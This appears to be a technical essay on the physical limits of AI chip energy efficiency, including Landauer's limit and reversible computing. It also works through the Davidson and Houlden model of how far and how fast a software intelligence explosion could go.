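The H100 is no longer the best chip. Nvidia followed it with the B200 and then Rubin, which is now on sale, and other large companies have designed their own. The table divides each chip's top speed by its power and gives the results in trillions of operations per joule:

| Chip | Power (watts) | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 700 | 1.4 | 2.8 | – |
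| Nvidia B200 | 1,000 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 1,800 | 2.2 | 9.7 | 19 |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | 750 | 1.7 | 6.8 | 14 |
| Google TPU v7 | 1,000 | 2.3 | 4.6 | – |
| Amazon Trainium 3 | 700 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Meta MTIA 400 | 1,200 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Estimated limit | – | 290 | 1,200 | 4,700 |

The B200's speeds come from Nvidia, and its power comes from a comparison by Andy Sun. Microsoft's *Maia 200* gives that chip's power as 750 watts. The speeds of the Maia, Google and Amazon chips come from a Microsoft table reproduced in heise's *Microsoft Azure*. That table estimates Maia's power at 880 watts, which would lower its efficiency by about 15%. The figures for Meta's chip come from Tom's Hardware's *Meta reveals four new MTIA chips built for AI inference*. Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* reported in March 2026 that the company had finished testing the MTIA 400 and was preparing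 to deploy it.

Nvidia also advertises a higher 4-bit speed for Rubin, 50 × 10¹⁵ operations a second instead of 35 × 10¹⁵. The higher figure includes operations that the chip skips because one of the numbers is close to zero. The table uses the lower figure because, in the model of the limit, the chip does every operation.

Rubin is the most efficient of these chips at 8-bit and 4-bit precision. The remaining room for improvement is:

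| Precision | Rubin at 1,800 watts | Rubin at 2,300 watts |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 132 times (2.1 OOMs) | 169 times (2.2 OOMs) |
| 8-bit | 121 times (2.1 OOMs) | 154 times (2.2 OOMs) |
| 4-bit | 242 times (2.4 OOMs) | 309 times (2.5 OOMs) |

The second column applies if Rubin needs the reported 2.3 kilowatts to reach its advertised speed. The 4-bit row is the most direct comparison because it doesn't depend on the rule for converting between precisions.

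After several years of progress, present technology still has a little over 2 OOMs of room for improvement. Rubin is a much better chip than the H100, but at 4-bit precision it is even further from its limit than the H100 is at 16-bit. Much of the recent progress has come from using shorter numbers, which raises the limit as well as the chip's speed.

### Gains from shorter numbers

An H100 working with 16-bit numbers does 1.4 trillion operations per joule, and a Rubin chip working with 4-bit numbers does 19 trillion, nearly 14 times as many. But at 16-bit precision, Rubin is only 1.6 times as efficient as the H100. The remaining factor of about nine comes from switching to 4-bit numbers.

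Chip designers now prioritize low-precision arithmetic. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report on Nvidia's conference presentation, describes a progression from 8-bit numbers in 2023 to 4-bit numbers and then to skipping values close to zero. Energy efficiency at 16-bit precision, meanwhile, has hardly changed. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) listed an earlier Meta chip as the most efficient at the time, at 2.1 trillion 16-bit operations per joule. The best in the 2026 table is 2.5 trillion, a gain of about 20% in two years.

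A 4-bit operation also does less than a 16-bit one, because a 4-bit number can take only 16 different values. Epoch AI corrects for this in its price figures by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits. With the same correction, Rubin is about 3.4 times as efficient as the H100 instead of 14 times. The gain is also about 3.4 times if both chips use 8-bit numbers.

Switching from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers is a one-time gain. Precision can be halved only twice more, to 2 bits and then to 1, and neither step would be useful unless models could still be trained at such low precision. The remaining improvement has to come from changes to transistors, wires and the amount of control circuitry.

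Chips do not yet get the full benefit of 4-bit numbers, though. According to the conversion rule, 4-bit operations should be 16 times as efficient as 16-bit ones, but they are only 4 times as efficient on the B200 and about 9 times on Rubin. One reason is that the energy needed to move a number falls only in proportion to its length.

The conversion rule may therefore be too steep. If a chip at the limit could do a quarter as many 16-bit operations as 4-bit ones, the H100 could still improve by a factor of about 830 at 16-bit precision, instead of 207. Rubin's figure of 242 at 4-bit precision would not change, so Rubin is the safer starting point.

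### How long 207 times would take

The efficiency of computers doubled about every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and every 2.7 years after that. Ho and colleagues also cite a doubling time of 2.7 years for graphics chips over the 15 years before their paper. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* gives 3.0 years for chips used in machine learning. More recently, Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimated that the efficiency of AI hardware improves by about 40% a year, doubling every 2.1 years.

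A 207-fold gain takes 7.7 doublings:

| Doubling time | 207 times (H100, 16-bit) | 121 times (Rubin, 8-bit) | 242 times (Rubin, 4-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 years | 23 years | 21 years | 24 years |
| 2.7 years | 21 years | 19 years | 21 years |
| 2.1 years (40% a year) | 16 years | 14 years | 16 years |

If Rubin is the starting point, progress at these rates would reach the limit between about 2040 and 2050. The faster rate may already include some gains from lower precision. H100 and Rubin systems are about four years apart. The 3.4-fold gain between them at 8-bit precision is about 36% a year, close to Epoch AI's trend, but the 1.6-fold gain at 16-bit precision is only about 12% a year. At 12% a year, the remaining 132-fold gain would take more than 40 years.

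Progress would probably also slow as chips approached the limit, because the easiest improvements would already have been made. AI that took over chip research could speed up progress, though delays in making new chips would limit the speedup. Without such help, chips gain only 0.10 to 0.15 OOMs a year at the rates in the table, while Epoch AI estimates that software gains about one OOM a year.

### Technologies outside the estimate

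The limit applies only to chips that resemble today's. Ho and colleagues allow for modern transistor shapes and much smaller parts, but they exclude several technologies that could use less energy:

- Analogue chips represent a number by a continuous quantity, such as a voltage, instead of a string of bits.
- Optical connections send data as light, which avoids charging long wires.
- In-memory computing does arithmetic where the data is stored, which avoids most of the cost of fetching it.
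- Spin-based devices store information in the magnetic orientation of electrons instead of their charge.
- Carbon nanotubes and other engineered nanomaterials could replace today's wires.
- Reversible designs recover most of the energy used to charge transistors and wires instead of losing it as heat.

Some of these technologies are closer to use than others. Nvidia already plans to use optical components in the networks that connect chips, although this is much easier than replacing the tiny wires inside each chip. In-memory computing would address the model's weakest assumption, that fetching data can become more efficient along with arithmetic.

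Reversible designs could reduce both parts of the energy equation, because the model assumes that a chip loses the stored energy each time it switches. These designs would need very different circuits. Ho and colleagues did not assess whether reversible designs are practical, but they think that training runs beyond 10³⁵ operations would probably require a radical change of this kind.

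## How far chips could go before thermodynamics stops them

Davidson and colleagues estimate that better chips could add about 6 OOMs, based on Landauer's limit, the least heat a device of any material or design must give off when it erases one bit of information. The limit applies only to erasure, so a computer that erased nothing could improve beyond that estimate.

### The heat from erasing a bit

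A bit can be 0 or 1. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it was before, so two possible states become one. This lowers the memory's entropy, a measure of how many states it could be in, by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy. They gain it as heat:

minimum heat = kT ln 2

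T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 K, about room temperature, the minimum is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule is therefore enough for about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures, which Davidson and colleagues round down to 3 × 10²⁰. Ho and colleagues give the minimum as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is kT without the factor of ln 2.

Experiments support the limit. According to *Bridging the Band Gap* (2021), physicists verified it in 2012 and demonstrated a quantum version in 2018.

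### From erasures to 6.5 OOMs

To turn the limit into FLOP/J, one needs to know how many bits a chip erases per operation. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and produces one, so it loses at least 8 bits. Davidson and colleagues add a little for intermediate steps and round to 10. They compare the result with about 10¹³ FLOP/J for the chips of early 2025:

3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule ÷ 10 erasures per operation = 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J

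3 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 10¹³ = 3 million, or 6.5 OOMs

Chips could improve by an estimated total of about 6 orders of magnitude (OOMs) before reaching thermodynamic limits. That total includes the 2 OOMs available within CMOS, so adding the two figures would count those gains twice. The other 4 OOMs need technologies that nobody yet makes at scale.

The starting point of 10¹³ was slightly too high for early 2025, when Nvidia's B200 reached less than half of that with 8-bit numbers. Starting from the B200 would make the gap 6.8 OOMs. Rubin comes very close to 10¹³, so 6.5 OOMs is right for the best chips of 2026.

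### How many bits an operation erases

Ten erasures per operation is close to the minimum. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) estimates that an operation on N-bit numbers loses at least N bits and, more realistically, N log N. For 8-bit numbers, with logarithms to base 2, that is 8 to 24 bits. The lower figure assumes ideal reversible gates, which keep enough information to recover their inputs. So although Davidson and colleagues describe their figure as a limit for non-reversible computing, it already requires circuits that are nearly reversible inside.

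An ordinary multiplier consists of logic gates, most of which turn two bits into one. This loses information, so each such gate must give off at least kT ln 2 of heat. *Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks based on Photoelectric Multiplication* (2018) lists five common designs for 8-bit multipliers, with 33 to 384 gates.

An estimate of 33 erasures per operation is probably too low, because the 4-bit multiplier that Ho and colleagues describe already has 16 AND gates and 12 adders, and each adder consists of several gates. But 384 is probably too high for an average operation, because chip makers count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, and adders need far fewer gates than multipliers. A middle value of about 110 seems reasonable, and it lowers the room for improvement from 6.5 OOMs to 5.5.

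### Reliable switching and moving data

A chip that used only the minimum energy for each bit would make constant errors. Heat makes electrons move at random, and the chance that one crosses an energy barrier of height E is proportional to e^(−E/kT). For a barrier of kT ln 2, this factor is 1/2, so the bit would flip almost at once. For a barrier of 30 kT, which is 43 times higher, the factor is about 10⁻¹³. This is why Ho and colleagues allow a factor of 10 to 100 for reliable storage.

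In principle, a device doesn't have to lose all that energy as heat. It could lower the barrier slowly, erase the bit, and raise the barrier again. But as *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) explains, reaching Landauer's limit requires staying in equilibrium throughout, which is impossible in finite time.

Ordinary memory cells may be unable to reach Landauer's limit, however slowly they erase data. *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025) reports measurements on silicon cells precise enough to count single electrons. The cells became less energy-efficient as their error rate fell, and they didn't reach the limit even when erasure was effectively infinitely slow. The researchers traced this to how the cells work, which prevents a bit from starting in thermal equilibrium.

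Moving data, already a weak point of the CMOS estimate, is a bigger problem here. Landauer's limit sets no minimum energy for moving a bit, because moving a bit doesn't erase it. But the energy now used to send one bit across a chip is enough for 18 million operations at 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J.

Better wires would reduce the energy needed to move data, but not enough to bring chips close to the thermodynamic limit. At the lowest capacitance and voltage in Ho and colleagues' ranges, charging a millimetre of wire takes 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules. Moving an 8-bit number that far would take as much energy as about 50,000 operations at the limit.

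The table combines these corrections, starting from 10¹³ FLOP/J:

| Erasures per operation | Energy per erasure, relative to the minimum | Limit (FLOP/J) | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 6.5 OOMs |
| 24 | 1 | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ | 6.2 OOMs |
| 110 | 1 | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 5.5 OOMs |
| 10 | 100 | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 4.5 OOMs |
| 110 | 30 | 10¹⁷ | 4.0 OOMs |
| 384 | 100 | 9 × 10¹⁵ | 3.0 OOMs |
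| 384, with moving data taking nine times as much energy as arithmetic | 100 | 9 × 10¹⁴ | 2.0 OOMs |

In the last row, the limit is slightly below the CMOS estimate of 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J for 8-bit numbers. The two nearly agree because that row assumes an ordinary multiplier with reliable switches and wires that use a lot of energy, which is essentially a very good CMOS chip. Most of the 4 OOMs beyond CMOS therefore depend on eliminating the safety margin, the extra erasures and the energy used to move data.

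For chips that erase information in the usual way, about 4 OOMs is a better central estimate than 6.5. Only 2 of those would be beyond CMOS. Going much further would require circuits that are at least partly reversible.

### The brain's energy efficiency

The brain shows what ordinary matter can do at body temperature. It runs on about 20 watts. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, it gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/J, about five times as many as Rubin with 8-bit numbers. The result depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's speed:

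| Brain speed (operations per second) | Power | FLOP/J | Compared with 10¹³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 20 watts | 5 × 10¹¹ | 1.3 OOMs lower |
| 10¹⁵ | 20 watts | 5 × 10¹³ | 0.7 OOMs higher |
| 10¹⁶ (*Scenarios and branch points*) | 10 watts | 10¹⁵ | 2 OOMs higher |
| 10¹⁷ | 20 watts | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 2.7 OOMs higher |

In *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, Frank and Edwards (2023) estimate that the brain's synapses carry 700 trillion signals a second, at 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules each. Treating one signal as equal to one 8-bit operation, they calculate that an H100 uses about eight times as much energy per operation as the brain. Their inputs give a factor of about six, but they count operations that the chip skips. Without the skipped operations, the factor is about 12 for the H100 and 3.6 for Rubin.

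The brain is good evidence that chips can improve by a factor of a few, and perhaps by 2 or 3 orders of magnitude. It isn't evidence that they can improve by 6, because each of the brain's signals uses about 10 million times Landauer's minimum energy. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes limits like Landauer's as conceptual yardsticks, far beyond current hardware.

The brain uses less energy to learn than an AI training run mostly because it needs fewer operations. A brain running at 20 watts for thirty years uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ joules. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP on Rubin chips at top speed would use about 10¹⁴ joules, or 5,000 times as much. The training run needs 1,000 times as many operations, which better software could reduce, but each operation uses only five times as much energy.

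### Computing without erasing

Reversible computing avoids Landauer's limit by keeping enough information to work backwards. An AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. If the output is 0, there are three possible pairs of inputs, so the gate has lost information. A reversible gate might instead output its first input unchanged, along with a second bit that shows whether the two inputs differ. Applying the gate again restores both inputs.

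A long calculation that uses such gates fills the memory with intermediate results. Erasing them would use the energy that the gates saved. Instead, the computer can copy the final answer and then "un-compute" the intermediate results by running the calculation backwards, which returns the rest of the memory to its starting state.

Switching a gate on today's chips takes at least 10⁻¹⁶ joules, about 35,000 times Landauer's minimum of kT ln 2, and an ordinary chip turns all of that energy into heat. A reversible chip can recover much of that energy through adiabatic switching, which changes voltages gradually instead of all at once.

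An ordinary circuit charges a wire or transistor with capacitance C straight from a supply at voltage V, which wastes ½CV². An adiabatic circuit spreads the same charge, CV, over a time t. The current is then CV/t, and pushing it through a resistance R wastes:

(CV/t)² × R × t = (RC/t) × CV²

Taking twice as long to charge a circuit halves the energy wasted. To waste a tenth as much as an ordinary circuit, it has to charge over a time t of 20 times RC, its natural charging time.

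Adiabatic switching and reversible logic depend on each other. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a tool for converting ordinary circuit designs into reversible ones, explains that charge can flow back to the supply only if the circuit un-computes the state that the charge represents. A circuit that throws away one bit therefore loses the full switching energy, not just kT ln 2.

### What reversibility costs

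The largest drawback is lost speed. If a chip runs at a tenth of its normal speed and uses a tenth of the energy per operation, its power falls a hundredfold. A data centre could then run 100 times as many chips on the same power, and together they would do ten times as many operations per second. Gaining 4 OOMs this way would take 100 million times as many chips.

This is a serious problem for an estimate in FLOP/J, because the gain in chip technology would depend on making enormously more chips. Better devices could reduce the problem by lowering R or C, so that circuits charge faster.

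Slow chips suit AI better than they suit most computing because AI tasks can be split among many processors working at the same time. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that the energy saved by running each chip more slowly outweighs the cost of running more of them. Cooler chips could also sit closer together, which would shorten the distance data travels.

Ordinary chips run far slower than their transistors can switch. Hanninen, Snider and Lent (2014) describe a transistor that could switch 115 billion times a second, but heat limits the chips built from it to between 1 and 3 billion. An adiabatic chip could use some of this spare speed to change voltages more gradually and still run as fast as an ordinary chip.

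Leakage limits how much energy a chip can save by running slower. A slower operation wastes less energy in switching but gives current more time to leak. Total waste is lowest when switching and leakage waste the same amount, and running any slower increases it.

Frank and Edwards accounted for leakage when they modelled adiabatic versions of the transistors on the industry's roadmap. Their preliminary results suggest that efficiency could improve by up to 2,400-fold, or 3.4 OOMs, beyond the transistors expected in 2037. This assumes that thermal noise doesn't yet cause too many errors, and that each die, or piece of silicon, uses only a hundredth of a watt. A 100-megawatt data centre would need ten billion such dies to use its full power, compared with 40,000 Rubin chips.

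Reversible circuits also need extra bits and steps. *RENESIS* lists spare bits that start with known values, leftover outputs that the calculation doesn't need, and un-computing. Un-computing every calculation by running it backwards roughly doubles the number of steps.

Correcting errors brings back some erasure, because the computer eventually has to discard its record of what went wrong. In principle, this costs very little. If each operation fails with probability p, the record holds this many bits per operation:

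H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With one error in a million operations, H is about 0.00002 bits. Erasing that much information per operation would take almost 50,000 times less energy than erasing one bit per operation. Real circuits would use much more energy, because detecting errors takes extra bits and gates that also waste energy.

### What working hardware has achieved

The most advanced reversible chip so far is Ice River, made by the London company Vaire Computing. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that in an August test the chip used about 30% less energy than an ordinary chip doing the same computation. Michael Frank, who now works at Vaire, called it the first chip to combine reversible logic with its own energy-recycling power supply.

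Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, which summarises a report in EE Times, reports that an ordinary circuit would have used 1.41 times as much energy as Ice River's adder and 1.77 times as much as its bank of capacitors. The adder's result matches the 30% saving. The chip handled data at 500 million cycles a second.

Before the test, Clarke's *Vaire tips 'reversible computing' circuit that recycles 50% of energy* reported that simulations predicted an energy saving of 50%. Hannah Earley, a Vaire co-founder, told Clarke that the company had focused on the power supply and kept the logic simple and unoptimised. A better design should therefore save more.

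The adder's gain is 0.15 OOMs, measured against a conventional circuit on the same 22-nanometre process, which is far older than those used for the latest AI chips. FirstPrinciples reports theoretical estimates of gains of up to 4,000-fold (3.6 OOMs) for reversible chips, and says Vaire hopes to have a competitive chip by 2027 or 2028. Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* describes the company's early chips as proof of concept rather than commercial products. Aatmesh Shrivastava, an engineer at Northeastern University, told Science News that the technology would take a long time to become mainstream.

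Researchers have come much closer to Landauer's limit with single bits. Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, used a thin film of niobium at 4.2 K, a temperature at which niobium is a superconductor and carries current without resistance. A vortex, which is a tiny whirlpool of current in the film, can sit in either of two neighbouring positions, representing 0 or 1.

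They pushed the vortex back and forth with an alternating current and used a magnetic sensor to measure how much its motion lagged behind the push, which gave the energy lost in each cycle. Their method couldn't measure an erasure directly, so they simulated one using the same model. In the simulation, erasing the bit took about five times Landauer's limit at 150,000 cycles a second. They expect about ten times the limit at 250 million cycles a second, the fastest such a memory could run.

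This is well within the safety margin of 10 to 100 times that Ho and colleagues allow for a reliable switch. But it is a single memory bit without logic gates or long wires, which account for most of the difficulty in getting from Landauer's limit to a useful chip.

### Why cooling doesn't help

Landauer's limit is proportional to temperature, so at 4.2 K it is 4 × 10⁻²³ joules, about 71 times lower than at 300 K. At ten times the 4.2 K limit, the vortex bit would still use less energy than the minimum for erasing a bit at room temperature.

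The saving disappears once the refrigerator is included. A refrigerator has to move heat from the cold chip to its warm surroundings, and the second law requires it to release at least T_hot/T_cold times as much heat as it removes:

10 × 4 × 10⁻²³ joules × (300 ÷ 4.2) = 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules

That is ten times the limit at room temperature, so even a perfect refrigerator would cancel the whole gain. *Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks* makes the same argument about electrical noise and notes that real refrigerators for such low temperatures release much more heat than the minimum. Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, points out that refrigeration considerably shrinks the vortex bit's claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips.

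Cooling can still save energy if it removes some other loss. Frank and Edwards suggest running adiabatic circuits at about 4 K to reduce leakage, which would let them switch more slowly before leakage took over. To save energy overall, cooling would have to cut the energy the circuits dissipate by a factor of more than 71 with an ideal refrigerator, and by several times that factor with a real one.

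## How the software limit sets the size of the explosion

Even if software has 11 OOMs of room for improvement, an explosion might not use all of it. How much it uses, and how quickly, depends on how much research speeds up as AI improves and slows down as good ideas run out. Davidson and Houlden model both effects in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. With their median inputs, software gains a little over 4 OOMs in the first year, then progress fades with much of the room unused.

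### The rule for each doubling

The simulation starts when a company deploys ASARA, and the stock of chips stays fixed from then on. It follows software one doubling at a time:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

The returns to software research, r, are the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each software doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1.

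The other parameter, p, measures diminishing returns to parallel labour. If a company suddenly had twice as many AI researchers, its software research would go 2^p times as fast. Davidson and Houlden use a median of 0.3 for p, so doubling the workforce makes research 23% faster. They get 0.3 by multiplying 0.6, which allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, by 0.5, the share of progress they attribute to research labour rather than experiments. They know of no good evidence for the 0.6. Their range for p is 0.15 to 0.6.

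Under the rule, a software doubling doubles the AI workforce, which makes research 2^p times as fast, but it also makes the next improvement harder to find, which slows research by a factor of 2^β. The ratio p/β is r. At the medians, p is 0.3 and β is 0.25, so r is 1.2 and the second doubling takes 3.4% less time than the first.

If r stayed above 1 forever, software would become infinitely good in a finite time. To prevent this, the model lowers r by the same amount after each doubling, so that r reaches zero at the limit. If r starts above 1, progress is fastest when r falls to 1. This happens after a fraction 1 − 1/r of the doublings to the limit, where r is the starting value. For a starting value of 1.2, the fraction is one sixth.

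### Converting years into doublings

Davidson and Houlden treat each OOM as a year of AI progress at recent rates, but the update rule needs doublings of software.

In this model, a doubling of software is any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. Epoch AI estimated that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months. Davidson and Houlden shorten this to six months to include improvements made after pretraining, then to three because a more efficient training run also produces a more capable model. Software therefore doubles four times a year. They assume software and chips have each contributed half of recent AI progress, so a year of overall progress is worth eight software doublings.

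A note in the paper instead mentions four doublings a year, but these are doublings of effective compute, each equivalent to about two software doublings. The published results also require eight software doublings a year. With only four, even a limit 16 years away would allow 64 software doublings, or 8 years of overall progress, so no simulation could reach 10 years, but 18% of them do.

At eight software doublings a year, the median distance of 11 years is 88 doublings. This slightly overstates the total, because it treats a year as four doublings of effective compute, a 16-fold gain, when a year is supposed to be a tenfold gain. Converting 11 orders of magnitude directly gives about 73 software doublings.

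### The initial speed-up

ASARA supplies 900 times as much research labour as the human staff, but it speeds up research by less than that because researchers duplicate work and must share a fixed supply of chips for experiments. Davidson and Houlden compare several estimates of the initial speed-up. In one survey, five AI researchers guessed that overall progress would become 2 to 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 5. Since chips supplied half of past progress, software would have to improve 10 times as fast to reach that mean. When the same people were asked about separate causes of the speed-up, their answers gave an estimate of 28 times.

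The model's own equation gives a 15-fold increase in speed. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the speed by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and having each think 30 times as fast multiplies it by another 30^0.5, or 5.5.

Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, because earlier AI systems may already have found some of the easier improvements. Their model puts no ceiling on the research speed-up from extra labour. Data from US manufacturing imply a ceiling of 5.7 times, which would make the median starting speed impossible.

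### How 1.4 becomes 1.2

The estimate of r starts from computer vision, which has the best data. Epoch AI found that each time the number of researchers doubled, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times. Davidson and Houlden then make five adjustments:

| Adjustment | Change | r after it |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision data | – | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
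| Improvements made after pretraining | × 1.45 | 4 |
| No growth in computation for experiments | × 0.75 | 3 |
| No growth in the size of training runs | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Easier gains used up before about 2030 | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The result depends heavily on the adjustment for capability. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that each doubling of training efficiency is worth 1.7 doublings of copies, while studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden used 2. Keeping the other adjustments in proportion, using 1.7 lowers r to 1.0, where progress no longer accelerates, and using 2.5 raises it to 1.5. If greater capability added nothing, r would be 0.6.

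Newer evidence supports the adjustment for fixed training runs. The factor of 9/16 comes from two measurements in image recognition, where efficiency doubled every 9 months by Epoch AI's estimate but every 16 months in an OpenAI study that held the level of ability fixed. Gundlach and colleagues' later projections for language models have doubling times of 7 and 13 months, which give almost the same ratio.

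The last adjustment to r depends on the distance to the software limit. Davidson and Houlden assume that software is 10 OOMs from its limit, so r falls by 0.17 for each OOM gained, and that software gains about 3 OOMs before full automation. But in their model variant that starts before full automation, the median distance is 14 OOMs. With that distance, r would fall by less than 0.4 over the 3 OOMs, to about 1.3. A more distant limit therefore helps an explosion both by leaving more room for software progress and by raising the starting value of r.

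Because all these steps are uncertain, Davidson and Houlden use a range from a third of the median to three times the median, or 0.4 to 3.6. They also estimate r without counting gains in capability. Starting again from 1.4, they lower the estimate to about 1 because a given gain in training efficiency usually reduces the compute needed to run a finished model by a smaller factor. They then raise it to between 1 and 2 to account for techniques such as distillation and lower-precision arithmetic.

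Epoch AI's estimates of r in other fields range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for general problem solvers, with 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best use of limited resources) and 1.6 for a common type of logic problem. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Daniel Eth, put r between 1 and 4.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later estimated 1.9 for language models (range 1.1 to 3.2) and 1.3 for computer vision (range 0.7 to 2.1). But in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, they call the evidence weak and say the usual growth model may have the wrong form. They recommend targeted experiments instead of more estimates from historical data.

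### A run with the median inputs

Before ASARA, software doubles every three months. With an initial speed-up of 8, the first doubling takes 0.375 months, or 11.4 days. Since r starts at 1.2 and the limit is 88 doublings away, r falls by 1.2 ÷ 88 = 0.0136 per doubling. Applying the rule repeatedly gives:

| Software doublings completed | Years of AI progress | r | Time the next doubling takes | Time since the start |
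|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 11 days | 0 |
| 15 | 1.9 | 1.00 | 9 days | 5 months |
| 30 | 3.8 | 0.79 | 12 days | 9 months |
| 45 | 5.6 | 0.59 | 50 days | 21 months |
| 60 | 7.5 | 0.38 | 3.8 years | 14 years |

Software completes about 35 doublings in the first year, equal to 4.4 years of AI progress. In the second year it gains only 1.4 more years of progress. After 29 months, software is improving more slowly than it did before ASARA, although 44% of the distance to the limit remains. Software never reaches the limit in practice, because the 71st doubling alone would take more than 300 years.

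Most of the "explosion" in this run comes from the jump in speed when AI takes over the research, and later acceleration adds very little. Software improves 8 times as fast as before ASARA at the start and 10.7 times as fast at the peak. If the speed had stayed at 8 times, the first year would have brought 4 years of progress instead of 4.4.

### When the limit matters

The table repeats the calculation with the limit at 6, 11 and 16 years, first for r = 1.2 and then for r = 2.4. The peak speeds compare software progress with its pace before ASARA:

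| Starting r | Distance to the limit (years) | Progress before the peak (years) | Peak speed | Progress in the first year (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6 | 1.0 | 9 times | 3.4 |
| 1.2 | 11 | 1.8 | 11 times | 4.4 |
| 1.2 | 16 | 2.7 | 12 times | 5.2 |
| 2.4 | 6 | 3.5 | 75 times | 5.8 |
| 2.4 | 11 | 6.4 | 460 times | 10.3 |
| 2.4 | 16 | 9.3 | 2,900 times | 14.7 |

When r starts only a little above 1, progress slows long before software gets close to the limit, so moving the limit has a modest effect. Adding ten years of room increases first-year progress by less than two years. Starting from the largest models of 2026 lowers the total room from 11 OOMs to 10, but reduces first-year progress only from 4.4 years to 4.3.

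At r = 2.4, software covers more than 90% of the distance to its limit within a year, and that limit almost completely determines the size of the explosion. The peak speeds in these rows shouldn't be taken literally, because at 460 times the old pace, software would double every five hours, while a leading model now takes about three months to train.

It also helps to vary each input across its whole range while keeping the others at their medians:

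| Input | Range | Progress in the first year (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.0 to 11 |
| Initial speed-up | 2 to 32 | 1.1 to 6.7 |
| Distance to the limit | 6 to 16 years | 3.4 to 5.2 |
| Returns to parallel labour, p | 0.15 to 0.6 | 4.3 to 4.5 |

For the first year, better estimates of r and the initial speed-up would be more useful than a better estimate of the limit, unless r is well above 1. The initial speed-up affects only the timing. Doubling it makes every stage happen twice as fast, but software progress still slows after the same number of doublings.

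### The results of the simulations

Davidson and Houlden ran a Monte Carlo simulation that drew all four inputs at random from their ranges. They then looked for the fastest year and the fastest four months in each run. The table gives the share of runs that reached 3 or 10 years of progress in those periods, along with the results for two variants of the model:

| Version | 3 years in 1 year | 3 years in 4 months | 10 years in 1 year | 10 years in 4 months |
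|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 57% | 41% | 18% | 12% |
| With time for retraining | 57% | 41% | 19% | 14% |
| With gradual automation | 59% | 48% | 32% | 24% |

Rounded, the main results are about a 60% chance of more than 3 years of overall AI progress within a year and about a 20% chance of more than 10. Three years of overall progress takes 6 years' worth of software progress at the old pace.

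The hand calculation helps explain both figures. With the other inputs at their medians, a starting r of 1 gives almost exactly 3 years of progress in the first year. About 58% of draws of r are above 1, close to the 57% of runs that reach 3 years. A run reaches 10 years only if its limit is more than 10 years of progress away, as it is in 60% of draws, and its r is high enough to get there quickly. Only about a quarter of draws have an r above 2.

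Three years of progress is roughly the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, or between ChatGPT's first model, GPT-3.5, and o3. Davidson and Houlden also give an example of six years of progress, based on Ryan Greenblatt's guess about the gains from more effective compute. In it, a company that starts with 30,000 AI researchers, each matching a top expert and thinking 30 times as fast as a person, could end with 30 million. Each would think 120 times as fast as a person and be about three times as far above a top expert as that expert is above a typical one.

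Other forecasts are more extreme in both directions. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, AI goes from a superhuman coder to a superintelligent AI researcher in eight months. Davidson and Houlden estimate that those eight months contain about six years of progress, and that the scenario covers about ten years in 13 months with the next stage included. They put the chance of even faster progress at roughly 20%. Erdil and Barnett estimate a gain of less than one OOM, whereas the median run gains 4.4 OOMs in its first year.

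### Time for retraining

New software often requires training a new model, and AI researchers can't wait three months for each one if software is doubling every few days. In the retraining variant, a company uses some of its software gains to shorten training. Each time the pace of progress doubles, training runs must become half as long, which uses up one software doubling.

This has little effect on the results because the pace doesn't double often. Davidson and Houlden calculate that in a typical accelerating run, software doubles about five times before the pace doubles once. Even in the r = 2.4 run with an 11-year limit, the pace rises 58-fold from start to peak, or about six doublings, so retraining would use up roughly 6 of the 88 software doublings. A three-month training run would also have to shrink to less than two days.

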